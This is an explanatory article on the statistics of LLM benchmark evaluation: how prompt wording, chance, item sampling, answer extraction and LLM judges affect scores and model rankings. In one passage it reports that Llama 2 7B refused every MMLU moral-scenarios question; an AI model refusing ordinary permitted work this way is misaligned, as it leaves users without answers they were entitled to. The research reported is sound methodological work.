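The researchers suggest that MMLU and GPQA have become saturated, meaning that many models now have similar knowledge of the material and differ mainly in robustness. However, they calculated the shares within each model, so the shares do not directly measure differences between models. Guessing could also produce a high share, because a model that does not know the answer to a hard GPQA question may well pick a different option whenever the wording changes.

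Step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced the accuracy lost to word-level changes. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without chain-of-thought prompting on three of the most harmful changes. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points without it (from 92.0 to 89.2 percent) and by 2.4 points with it (from 93.0 to 90.6 percent). The difference is less than half a point but statistically significant because the analysis covered almost 250,000 answers. The analysis left out questions where the software could not find an answer in the reply, so it does not show whether reasoning prevents that kind of failure.

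The benefit may have been small because the changes also damaged the reasoning. An LLM judge rated the reasoning about 2 points lower on a 100-point scale when the prompt contained errors, and correct answers tended to have higher-rated reasoning.

Romanou and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the brittleness score. Like PSS, it misses changes from one wrong answer to another. It also depends on the list of prompt changes, because harsher changes would raise any model's prompt share. The scores can therefore rank models tested with the same list, but a prompt share of one half is not a fixed property of a model.

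### Separating prompts from chance

Brittlebench ran each model once on each version of an item, so the share of variance it attributes to prompts also includes chance. If a model had a 50 percent chance of getting each of items C and D right, whatever the prompt, one run per prompt could easily produce the results in the four-by-four table. The two-part split would then assign half the variance to prompts, although the wording had no effect.

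Repeated runs can separate the effect of wording from chance. If the model gets item C right in ten out of ten runs under prompts 1 and 3 and in none under prompts 2 and 4, the wording matters. If it gets the item right in about five runs out of ten under every prompt, the variation is due to chance. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* similarly describes a model's score on a question as its average over endless repetitions plus a random component.

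With repeated runs, the variance has three parts. Let $q_{ij}$ be the probability that the model gets item $i$ right under prompt $j$, and let $\bar q_i$ be the average of that probability over prompts. Then

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_i(\bar q_i)}_{\text{items}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\text{Var}_j(q_{ij})\big]}_{\text{prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{ij}\big[q_{ij}(1-q_{ij})\big]}_{\text{chance}}$$

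Romanou and colleagues also derive this version, but they drop the chance term because they assume their models gave nearly the same reply every time. They acknowledge that this makes the share of variation they attribute to prompts an upper bound.

Without repeated runs, it is hard to estimate how much chance inflates the share, but the effect could be substantial. In Faghih and colleagues' repeated runs of Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, chance alone could account for nearly two-fifths of the disagreement between wordings.

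### Treating items as a sample

The items can also add uncertainty, depending on what the score is supposed to represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions the benchmark could have contained.

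Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 items right and would give the same answers if tested again. Its benchmark accuracy is 80 percent with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is less certain, because another 100 items might have been easier or harder. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in an estimate, is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100}$, or 4 percentage points.

Evaluators often report this standard error without saying which accuracy they mean. NIST's web summary *New Report* explains that the usual formula is valid for generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to say that one would do better on similar questions.

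Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. A simple model of this kind is

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \mu + a_i, \qquad a_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of a correct answer to item $i$, $\mu$ is the language model's general ability, and $a_i$ is higher for easier items. The left-hand side is the log odds, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. The evaluator runs each item several times, and the software estimates how much the items differ in difficulty.

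The researchers applied their method to 22 commercial models on three benchmarks. The method gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averaging, but with narrower confidence intervals. This gain in precision depends on extra assumptions, such as how item difficulties are distributed. The method can also help find faulty items. On GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, the estimated difficulty of a question had little relation to the difficulty label its writer had given it.

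Like the Brittlebench split, the method separates variance between questions from variance within a question. In an example from NIST, a set of models averaged about 83 percent on each of two reasoning tasks, one made up of word problems about a table of penguins and the other of judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on individual questions in the penguin task, but their performance varied more from question to question than it did in the logic task. With right-or-wrong scoring, two tasks with the same average accuracy have the same total variance, so the task with more variance between questions must have less within them.

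In the NIST analysis, variation "within a question" means differences among a model's answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly, while in Brittlebench it also includes differences caused by changes in wording. The NIST method has no separate statistical term for prompts.

### Total evaluation error

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, puts items, prompts, models, temperature and chance into a single equation. The method, which Messing calls total evaluation error, treats each result as a sum of effects:

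$$Y = \mu + \underbrace{\alpha_i + \rho_v + \tau_h + \lambda_m}_{\text{average effects}} + \underbrace{(\alpha\rho)_{iv} + (\alpha\lambda)_{im} + (\rho\lambda)_{vm} + (\alpha\tau)_{ih} + (\rho\tau)_{vh}}_{\text{interactions}} + \epsilon$$

The overall average is $\mu$. The next four terms are the average effects of item $i$, prompt $v$, temperature $h$ and model $m$. The last term, $\epsilon$, covers chance and anything else the equation leaves out.

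The terms in brackets are interactions, which are effects of particular combinations. For example, $(\alpha\rho)_{iv}$ is large when a prompt helps with some items and hurts with others. All the variance from prompts in the four-by-four table comes from this interaction. Every prompt has the same average score, so $\rho_v$ is zero, but prompt 1 works for item C and fails for item D.

The equation is a mixed-effects model, with both random and fixed effects. Messing treats items and prompts as random effects, since the evaluator could have used other questions or wordings. Temperature and model are fixed effects. Software estimates a variance for each random effect, written $\sigma^2$ with the matching symbol.

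An evaluator can use these variances to predict the uncertainty of a model's average score. With $N$ items, $V$ prompts and $R$ runs of each combination, for one model at one temperature,

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2+\sigma_{\alpha\tau}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_\rho^2+\sigma_{\rho\tau}^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{\alpha\rho}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{NVR}$$

Using more items reduces the effects of item difficulty, item-prompt interactions and chance, but not $\sigma_\rho^2$, the variance in prompts' average scores, or the interaction between prompt and temperature. Only averaging over more prompts reduces those. For example, a prompt that lowers accuracy by 3 points overall will do so however many items the evaluator uses.

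A hypothetical model with an accuracy of about 74 percent illustrates the size of the difference. Its variance is 0.10 for items, 0.001 for prompts' average effects, 0.04 for item-prompt interactions and 0.05 for chance, ignoring temperature. The average effect of prompts makes up only about 0.5 percent of the variance of a single answer. The table shows that effect's share of the variance of the average score when each item-prompt combination is run once.

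| Items | Prompts | Standard error of average score | Share from prompts' average effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.4 points | 34% |
| 100 | 4 | 3.8 points | 17% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 3.2 points | 98% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.6 points | 95% |

Going from 100 to 10,000 items with one prompt reduces the standard error by less than half, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the prompt. With 10,000 items, an evaluator who ignored prompt variation would calculate a standard error of only about 0.4 points.

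Messing simulated how often 95 percent confidence intervals contain the true value when they are calculated from one randomly chosen prompt, LLM judge and temperature. They should contain it 95 percent of the time, but did so 45 percent of the time with 20 items and 5 percent with 2,000. More items made the intervals narrower but left them centred on the wrong value. Messing set the effects of prompt, judge and temperature to similar sizes to make the problem easy to see, so these figures are not estimates for any real benchmark.

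#### Results on MMLU

Messing tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat v3.1 on 200 MMLU items. Differences between items within a subject accounted for 43 percent of the variance of a single answer. Another 21 percent came from interactions between items and models, meaning that the models got different items right. Chance accounted for 20 percent, and the average effect of prompts accounted for less than 1 percent.

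On MMLU, with 200 items and four prompts, the prompt terms made up 2.7 percent of the variance of the estimated mean score. Even so, when Messing compared ways to allocate a fixed number of model calls, using as many items as possible and then adding prompts halved the error of the estimate compared with using a single prompt. With one prompt, extra calls stopped helping once all 200 items had been used.

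These two results are compatible. When an evaluator uses every available item and only wants the score on those items, the choice of items adds no uncertainty, so prompt effects make up a larger share of the remaining uncertainty. In NIST's terms, prompts matter relatively more for benchmark accuracy than for generalized accuracy.

#### Results on AILuminate

AILuminate is a safety benchmark that tests how models respond to hazardous requests. Messing sent 36 of its requests to four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and got 141 usable replies. Three LLM judges then rated each reply as safe or unsafe. Each judge used five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination. The whole experiment took 50,760 calls and cost about $12.

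Here an "item" is a request together with a model's reply, and the prompt variants are instructions to the judge. The results therefore don't show how sensitive the four models were to the wording of the requests.

Interactions between items and judges accounted for 44 percent of the variance, meaning that the judges disagreed about which replies were safe. Prompt wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5 percent. According to Messing's formula, doubling the number of items would cut the variance of the estimated safety rate by 39 percent, and using one judge instead of three would more than double that variance.

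These percentages also depend on whether variation is measured in probabilities or log-odds. Judges rated 94 percent of the replies as safe, and near such extremes a small difference in probability becomes a large difference in log-odds. When Messing repeated the analysis with log-odds, the share from item-judge interactions rose from 44 to 87 percent, though the ranking of the main sources stayed much the same.

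### Why one study finds half and another 2.7 percent

The Brittlebench figure of about half and Messing's figure of 2.7 percent measure different things. Brittlebench divides the variance of single right-or-wrong results, so its prompt share includes every flip between right and wrong, even flips that cancel out in the score or are due to chance. Messing's figure concerns the uncertainty of an average over 200 items and four prompts, in which most of those flips have cancelled out.

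Both kinds of figure can describe the same model. For the hypothetical model above, the Brittlebench method would give a prompt share of 48 percent, because it adds together the prompt, interaction and chance terms. The average effect of prompts would account for only 0.5 percent of the variance of a single answer, but 29 percent of the variance of the mean over 200 items and four prompts. Messing's much lower figure implies that the four prompts produced very similar average scores.

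This difference is not surprising, because the two studies used very different prompts. Messing mostly used a language model to paraphrase prompts, keeping the task and answer format the same. Messing warns that such paraphrases may resemble each other more than prompts written by different people would, and so treats the estimates as a lower bound. Brittlebench included heavy typing errors and rows of quotation marks. Its paraphrases lowered the accuracy of most models by less than a point, which fits Messing's result fairly well.

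However, Messing left a fifth prompt out of the 2.7 percent calculation, and including it would have raised the figure to 70 percent. A variance estimate from four or five prompts depends heavily on whether one of them happens to work badly.

In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 language models to rate transcripts of mathematics lessons and measured how far the ratings were from the pupils' actual learning gains. The average effect of prompts explained about 2 percent of the variation in the squared errors, but this estimate was similarly uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 58 percent. Much of the variation came from interactions involving particular transcripts, so a prompt that reduced the error on one lesson could increase it on another.

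Variance within items matters more to someone asking a model a single question, because flips on other questions cannot cancel out a wrong answer to that one. A comparison of two models' benchmark scores depends more on the uncertainty of the averages. Estimating that uncertainty well takes enough prompts that one unusual wording cannot determine the result.

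## Correct answers lost by the scoring method

A new prompt can lower a benchmark score even when the model gets just as many questions right. This happens when the prompt changes the form of the answers and the scoring software no longer recognizes them.

### Answers the software does not recognize

Suppose the software searches each reply for the words "answer is" followed by a letter. One template in *Flaw or Artifact?* has the model write "I have chosen option" and then its choice. Another just ends with "Response:". A model could follow either template, choose the right option and still get no credit under that rule.

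Here is an imaginary model that answers the same 100 questions under two prompts.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that the software recognizes | 76 | 45 |
| Right answers that the software misses | 4 | 33 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 22 |
| **Benchmark score** | **76%** | **45%** |

The score falls by 31 points, although the model gets only two fewer questions right. If the software never credits a wrong answer, the score under prompt $j$ is

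$$s_j = a_j\, r_j$$

where $a_j$ is the share of questions the model gets right and $r_j$ is the share of those right answers that the software recognizes. In the example, $r$ falls from 0.95 to 0.58. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell whether $a$ or $r$ has changed.

*ABCD* (2026) used a similar rule on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The rule found an answer in over 95 percent of replies from most models, but in only 70 to 80 percent of replies from two DeepSeek models, mainly because those models left out spaces. In such cases, MMLU-Pro's own code falls back on the last standalone capital letter from A to J. That letter can be the pronoun "I", so a reply that ends with "I hope this helps" could be scored as option I.

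*Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B scored 0 out of 200 on a test where most tasks require a final line starting with "ANSWER:". Spot checks found replies that reasoned correctly to the right answer but lacked that line.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured how rule-based scoring loses correct answers for 36 open-weight models on 15 benchmarks. They asked every model to finish with "Final answer:" and compared the rule-based scores with the verdicts of an LLM judge, which agreed with human graders 97.5 percent of the time. The rule-based scorer sometimes could not find an answer, and sometimes found one but failed to match it to the key, as can happen when the reply has "2$" and the key has "2.00".

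| Model | Type of question | Accuracy lost (points) | Answer not found | Answer found but not matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Mathematics | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Answers from a passage | 28.7 | 0.0 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | Multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Multiple choice | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The passage questions are scored by word overlap, so a correct but wordy answer loses marks. The tests used only one wording of each question, so these results do not measure prompt sensitivity directly. But they show that recognition rates differ greatly between models and tasks, and the rates could easily differ between prompts too.

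Scoring methods also reject correct answers from newer models. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on puzzles from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. The scoring software compared answers with the key by position, so one missing line could make it reject the correct answers that followed. Better answer extraction raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 61.0 to 75.1 out of 100, and that of the open model GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0. Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from 49.6 to 56.4 and overtook GPT-5.6 Sol, which stayed at 52.2.

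In a related contest for small models, 33 teams tried chain-of-thought prompting, and it lowered scores on average. This was partly because the reasoning used up the time limit and partly because it made the answers harder to extract, so a prompt can improve a model's reasoning and still lower its score.

### When probability goes to the wrong option

Likelihood scoring can miss correct answers even though there is no reply to misread, because it ignores any probability the model gives to phrases outside the list of options. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of "computer" and "PC". If only "computer" is an option, the score ignores any probability the model gives to "PC".

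*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) works out when probability given to phrases outside the answer options can change the result, using a question whose correct answer is "whirlpool bath" and whose wrong options include "puddle". Suppose a model gives "puddle" a probability of 0.35, "whirlpool bath" 0.25 and the other options 0.10 in total. The remaining 0.30 goes to phrases that are not options. If more than 0.10 of it goes to synonyms of the correct answer, such as "hot tub", the model gives the correct meaning more probability than "puddle" but is still marked wrong. If the phrases outside the options had less than 0.10 in total, they could not have changed the result.

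Comparing only the letters A to D avoids most synonyms, but a chat model may begin its reply with a word such as "Sure" instead of a letter. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable letter with the option the model chose in its written reply. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the two differed on 51 percent of MMLU questions. The model's accuracy was 41.0 percent when scored on its written replies but 34.9 percent when scored on the letter probabilities. For the stronger Mixtral 8x7B, the two differed on only 9 percent of questions, and accuracy was almost the same under both methods.

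The prompt can also make a particular label more probable. Wang and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B opinion survey questions after a dummy example that ended with "Answer: C". C was then the most probable letter about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when the prompt only asked the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were much more evenly spread.

For five of the six models, written answers also changed less than letter probabilities when the researchers shuffled the options. Some of that stability may come from refusals, since a model that always refuses is consistent. Llama 2 7B refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, so it scored zero on that subject when graded on its written replies, although likelihood scoring gave it credit for answers that users would not have received.

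*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) found that switching between generation and likelihood scoring made models lose more of their correct answers than changing the option order or prompt format did.

### Rescoring with a language model

*Flaw or Artifact?* tested how much prompt sensitivity would remain under better scoring. It ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. Four models were open (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three were commercial (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). GPT-4o wrote the templates by paraphrasing standard prompts. For multiple choice, the templates varied in their instruction, option labels and form of reply.

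The researchers then compared conventional scoring with an LLM judge. Conventional scoring used likelihoods on the three multiple-choice benchmarks, word overlap on NarrativeQA (questions about stories) and an extraction rule on MATH (competition mathematics). SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, had no conventional method. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and checked whether the reply matched the correct answer.

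On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the judge scored the answers, accuracy averaged 90 percent, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point.

Model rankings also became more stable. The researchers compared the rankings under each pair of templates using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. With four models, swapping two adjacent models lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

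| Benchmark | Models compared | Rank agreement, conventional scoring | Rank agreement, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama 3.1 and 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | All 7 | – | 0.81 |

The improvement also appears in an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat. Using the judge cut the standard deviation from 0.141 to 0.018 and raised average accuracy from 37 to 56 percent.

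The multiple-choice comparison changes both the scoring method and what is scored, because the judge scores written replies while likelihood scoring uses probabilities. The comparison does not include a simple rule for finding the answer letter in the written replies, which might also have removed much of the variation.

Gemma 2's lowest score, 25 percent, is no better than guessing, so likelihood scoring probably failed completely under some templates. A likely cause is that four of the 12 templates number the options instead of lettering them. The researchers report that switching from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of the four open models. If Gemma 2 had scored 25 percent with those four templates and 90 percent with the other eight, the standard deviation would have been 0.31, close to the actual 0.28.

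On MATH, scores varied little whether the judge or a rule graded the answers. The rule-based software extracted the final answer and used an algebra program to check whether it was equivalent to the key, so that 1/2 would match 0.5. But the MATH templates differed only slightly, mainly in headings such as "Problem" and "Solution" and in their worked examples, which also showed the model how to present its answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave no worked examples, and their rule agreed with the judge on only 73 percent of MATH answers, even though it also checked for mathematical equivalence.

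### The sensitivity that remains

Three students checked the results of *Flaw or Artifact?* by hand. They graded Gemma 2's replies on the multiple-choice benchmarks and GPT-4.1 mini's replies on the rest, covering 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The table shows how often a question got the same grade under every template and the share of variance that comes from prompts, the measure used in Brittlebench.

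| Benchmark | Same grade under all 12 templates | Share of variance from prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 86% | 22% |
| OpenBookQA | 80% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% | 30% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% | 25% |
| MATH | 68% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | 88% | 19% |
| All six together | 73% | 17% |

The variance shares follow from Fleiss' kappa ($\kappa$), the agreement statistic that the researchers published. With $n$ templates, the share is $(1-\kappa)(n-1)/n$. The share is lowest for the six benchmarks combined because differences between benchmarks add to the variance between items.

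The researchers conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. That is a fair description of the average scores in their experiment, but a much less accurate one of individual answers. Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely changed, yet 14 percent of the questions in the human check flipped at least once. On GPQA Diamond, 48 percent did, perhaps because Gemma 2 was guessing at many of these hard questions. The 88 percent figure for SimpleQA may overstate how stable the answers were, since it doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another.

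Romanou and colleagues used harsher prompt changes and found larger prompt shares in most open-weight models, even though they asked for only the answer letter.

*The Calibration Floor* (2026), which examined whether small models can correct their own mistakes, supports the idea that formatting can distort results in either direction. Under one prompt, extraction failures mostly affected the revised answers, so revision looked harmful. Under a repaired prompt, the failures mostly affected the first answers, so revision looked helpful. The estimated change in the content of the answers was small under both prompts.

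### Mistakes by the judge

An LLM judge can hide real sensitivity. Suppose it rejects a share $m$ of right answers and accepts a share $f$ of wrong ones. A model with true accuracy $a$ then gets a score of

$$a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

Suppose a judge marks a fraction $m$ of correct answers as wrong and a fraction $f$ of wrong answers as correct. If both rates are the same under every prompt, the measured accuracy gap between any two prompts is the true gap multiplied by $1-m-f$. With $m = 0.1$ and $f = 0.2$, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 7. If the error rates change with the prompt, they can also create a gap where none exists.

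Judges make different kinds of mistakes. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test using Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge erred mainly by accepting answers that human graders rejected. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), however, of 624 answers judged against reference answers, 5 were wrongly accepted and 66 were wrongly rejected, mostly because the list of accepted answers was incomplete.

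*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that showing LLM judges the correct solution helped them reject wrong answers that looked plausible, but did not help them accept correct answers in an unexpected form. When given a false solution on five questions, all five judges gave zero to replies that a human had given full marks.

A judge's verdicts can also depend on the wording of its own instructions. In a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges given two equivalent prompts preferred the same reply under both on only seven or eight of ten questions. But choosing the better of two replies is harder than checking one reply against a reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that judges without a reference answer agreed poorly with human graders.

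Judge errors are unlikely to explain the fall in Gemma 2's standard deviation from 0.28 to 0.005. On ARC-Challenge, the judge and the students agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.98. The judge's results are less certain on NarrativeQA, where kappa was only 0.67.

### Failing to follow a format and failing to know the answer

In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave 20 instruction-tuned models MMLU questions with options labelled by letters, numbers or Roman numerals. They told the models to reply with only the label and marked anything else wrong. Average accuracy was 63 percent with numbers, 42 percent with letters and 33 percent with Roman numerals. Phi-3 14B scored 64 percent with numbers and zero with letters. Its score with numbers shows that it could answer many of the questions, so the zero reflects the form of its replies.

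The researchers also removed the text of the options and left only the labels, so the models had to guess. A model that always gave a valid label would have been right about 25 percent of the time. When the labels were letters, the models averaged 14 percent, which suggests that only a little over half of their replies were valid.

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) separates the two kinds of failure by counting only items that a model can already do. It first gives the model a standard instruction, then one that requires a different response. The failure rate is the share of items answered correctly under the standard instruction on which the model gives the same answer again:

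$$\text{IFFR} = P(\hat y^{\,ns} = y \mid \hat y^{\,s} = y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, and $\hat y^{\,s}$ and $\hat y^{\,ns}$ are the model's answers under the standard and non-standard instructions.

An evaluator can treat formats similarly by measuring the share of a model's right answers that come in the wrong form. For the imaginary model at the start of this section, that share is 5 percent under prompt 1 and 42 percent under prompt 2. Dropping unreadable replies is riskier, because if a model runs out of space on the hardest questions, its accuracy on the remaining ones will overstate its overall accuracy.

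The more useful score depends on how the model will be used. Someone reading a chat reply will understand "I'd go with the second one", so a good judge gives the more relevant score. A program that expects a single letter may fail on the same reply, and its developer needs to know how often that will happen.

Developers can sometimes prevent format failures by allowing the model to produce only tokens that fit the required format. *The Calibration Floor* extracted answers again this way in 14 tests, and all the resulting answers were readable.

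## Whether model rankings hold when the prompt changes

People who read a leaderboard usually care more about which model is better than about the exact scores. A new prompt can change every score on a benchmark without changing the models' order.

### When a prompt change reverses the order

Suppose model A scores 80 percent and model B scores 76 percent under prompt 1. The table shows two possible results under prompt 2.

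| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2, if both lose 10 points | Prompt 2, if A loses 10 points and B loses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Model B | 76% | 66% | 74% |
| **A's lead** | **4** | **4** | **−4** |

Messing's equation for total evaluation error shows why. Ignoring chance, A's lead over B under prompt $v$ is

$$s_{Av}-s_{Bv} = (\lambda_A-\lambda_B) + \big[(\rho\lambda)_{vA}-(\rho\lambda)_{vB}\big]$$

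The first bracket is the average gap between the models. The second is the difference in how well the prompt suits each model. The prompt's average effect, $\rho_v$, appears in both scores, so it cancels out. The order reverses only if the second bracket has the opposite sign to the first and is larger in magnitude, so models with similar average scores swap ranks most easily.

In Brittlebench, Qwen3 32B beat Claude Opus 4.5 on the original items, but Claude led 76.7 to 76.1 percent under the most harmful padding.

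### Rankings under paraphrased instructions

Mizrahi and colleagues collected about 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks. Nearly all the results came from 16 open models, and the researchers ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models. All 20 models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The researchers measured how well the templates agreed on the order of the models with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if every template gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. With $m$ templates and $n$ models,

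$$W = \frac{\text{Var}(R_1,\ldots,R_n)}{m^2(n^2-1)/12}$$

where $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks over all the templates. The denominator is the variance that these sums would have if every template gave the same ranking. If the templates disagree, good and bad ranks cancel out and the sums end up close together.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Templates per task | Lowest $W$ | Highest $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
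| LMENTRY (simple language tasks) | 10 | About 240 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 15 | About 175 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| BIG-bench Lite | 14 | 7 to 12 | 0.32 | 0.91 |

With hundreds of templates, $W$ is almost the same as the average Spearman correlation between pairs of templates. The LMENTRY figures are therefore in the same range as most of the correlations that *Flaw or Artifact?* reported for conventional scoring. Those correlations were higher when an LLM judge did the scoring.

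Formatting may also explain part of the difference between LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard. The models did so badly on BIG-bench Hard that Mizrahi and colleagues tested only the 11 largest and added an example of the answer format to every prompt. That example probably prevented some failures that depended on the template.

On 15 of the 25 LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard tasks, at least one pair of templates ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. In one case, the model T0pp fell from first place to ninth. But these were the most extreme of the more than 15,000 possible pairs of 175 templates, so they are weak evidence of how much rankings change between two ordinary paraphrases. $W$ is a better measure of that. Each template also ran on only 100 items, and some of the changes in order would probably disappear with more items.

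The ranking also depended on whether the researchers compared the models' best scores or their average scores. On LMENTRY, models based on Meta's LLaMA did about as well as those based on Google's T5 when each used its best template. The LLaMA-based models had lower average scores because they gave almost no correct answers with many of the paraphrased templates.

Changing other parts of the evaluation harness can also reorder models. In *When Benchmarks Are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) changed the evaluation set-up behind a public leaderboard, and models moved by several positions, according to Parupudi's summary.

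### The fragility grid

In a test published in August 2026, Parupudi gave 12 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters the same 3,679 four-option questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC and HellaSwag (a test of choosing how a passage continues). Each model answered every question under 26 configurations, which Parupudi calls the fragility grid.

Twenty-four of the configurations use generation scoring and combine four templates with six option orders. The other two use likelihood scoring. Parupudi chose configurations that an ordinary evaluator might use and made none deliberately difficult. The reference configuration has plain letter labels and keeps the options in their original order.

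Gemma 4 31B came first under the reference configuration with 88 percent, but its score ranged from 31 to 89 percent across the grid. Four models each came first under at least one configuration.

| Type of configuration | Number | Winner | Winning score | Lead over second place (items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain letters | 6 | Gemma 4 31B | 87–89% | 158–206 |
| Letters in parentheses | 6 | Gemma 4 31B | 81–82% | 187–240 |
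| Numbers | 6 | Qwen3 14B | 60–63% | 91–292 |
| Letters, with a longer instruction | 6 | Gemma 4 31B (4), Qwen3 14B (2) | 74–75% | 7–27 |
| Likelihood scoring | 2 | Llama 3.3 70B (1), Mixtral 8x7B (1) | 61% | 1–3 |

Only two of the four models that ranked first ever had a clear lead. Of the other two, Llama 3.3 70B led by one item and Mixtral 8x7B by three, and Mixtral never ranked first when TruthfulQA was excluded. But Mixtral ranked eleventh under the reference configuration, so even a near tie for first is a big change.

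Numbering the options instead of lettering them changed which model scored highest under all six option orders. It also lowered the top score by about 25 points on the same questions. Format failures probably explain much of that drop. The models could write only eight tokens, and the software marked an answer wrong if those tokens contained no valid label. When looking for a letter, it first converted the reply to capitals, so it could also mistake the article "a" for option A. Parupudi leaves separating wrong answers from unreadable ones to future work. Until someone does that, it is unclear whether Qwen3 14B was better at answering numbered questions or just better at replying with a number.

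On average across the whole grid, a configuration reversed the reference order of about 29 percent of the 66 model pairs. One configuration's ranking was essentially unrelated to the reference ranking.

#### Scoring method and wording

Parupudi compared the three kinds of change by varying one at a time from the reference configuration and counting the items that a model got right every time. The models averaged 75 percent under the reference configuration alone.

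| What changed | Configurations compared | Items right under all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 6 | 60% |
| Template | 4 | 40% |
| Scoring method | 3 | 31% |
| Everything | 26 | 11% |

Scoring method had the largest effect on 9 of the 12 models, even though it had the fewest configurations and so the fewest chances to turn a right answer into a wrong one. However, the two likelihood prompts contain only the question, without the options, so the comparison changes the prompt as well as the scoring. The earlier comparison on ARC-Easy by Biderman and colleagues also changes both.

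Changing the scoring method or the template could also change which model came first. Gemma 4 31B fell to ninth place with one prompt and tenth with the other under likelihood scoring. Under generation scoring, Qwen3 14B ranked ahead of it when the options were numbered.

### Whether stable items can rank models

Parupudi also makes a stronger claim, that the items models answer stably do not support the order of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. An item is stable for a model if the model gets it right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26. For each pair of neighbours in the reference ranking, Parupudi looked only at the items stable for both.

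The two models in each pair always tied on those items. In five of the 11 pairs, they got the same items right and wrong. In four, they differed on one item, and in the other two, their differences cancelled out. On average, the other items accounted for 95.7 percent of the gap between neighbouring models. Parupudi concludes that "the order is not in the data".

But the test would probably produce ties even if one model were clearly better. Only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 items (2 to 9 percent) were stable for both models in a pair, and such an item separates the models only if one gets it right all 26 times and the other never does.

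Imagine that model A has a 95 percent chance of answering any item correctly under any configuration, and model B has an 85 percent chance. With this many items, A would almost certainly win by about 10 points under every configuration. The expected number of items that both models answer stably is

$$3{,}679 \times 0.95^{26} \times 0.85^{26} \approx 14$$

Both models would get all 14 right, because the chance that B fails an item 26 times in a row is practically zero. They would therefore tie on the stable items despite being 10 points apart.

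Guessing also rarely produces stable errors. Each of the four answers appears first in at least one of the grid's six option orders. A model that knew nothing and always chose the first option would therefore get each item right under some configurations, so none of its errors would count as stable.

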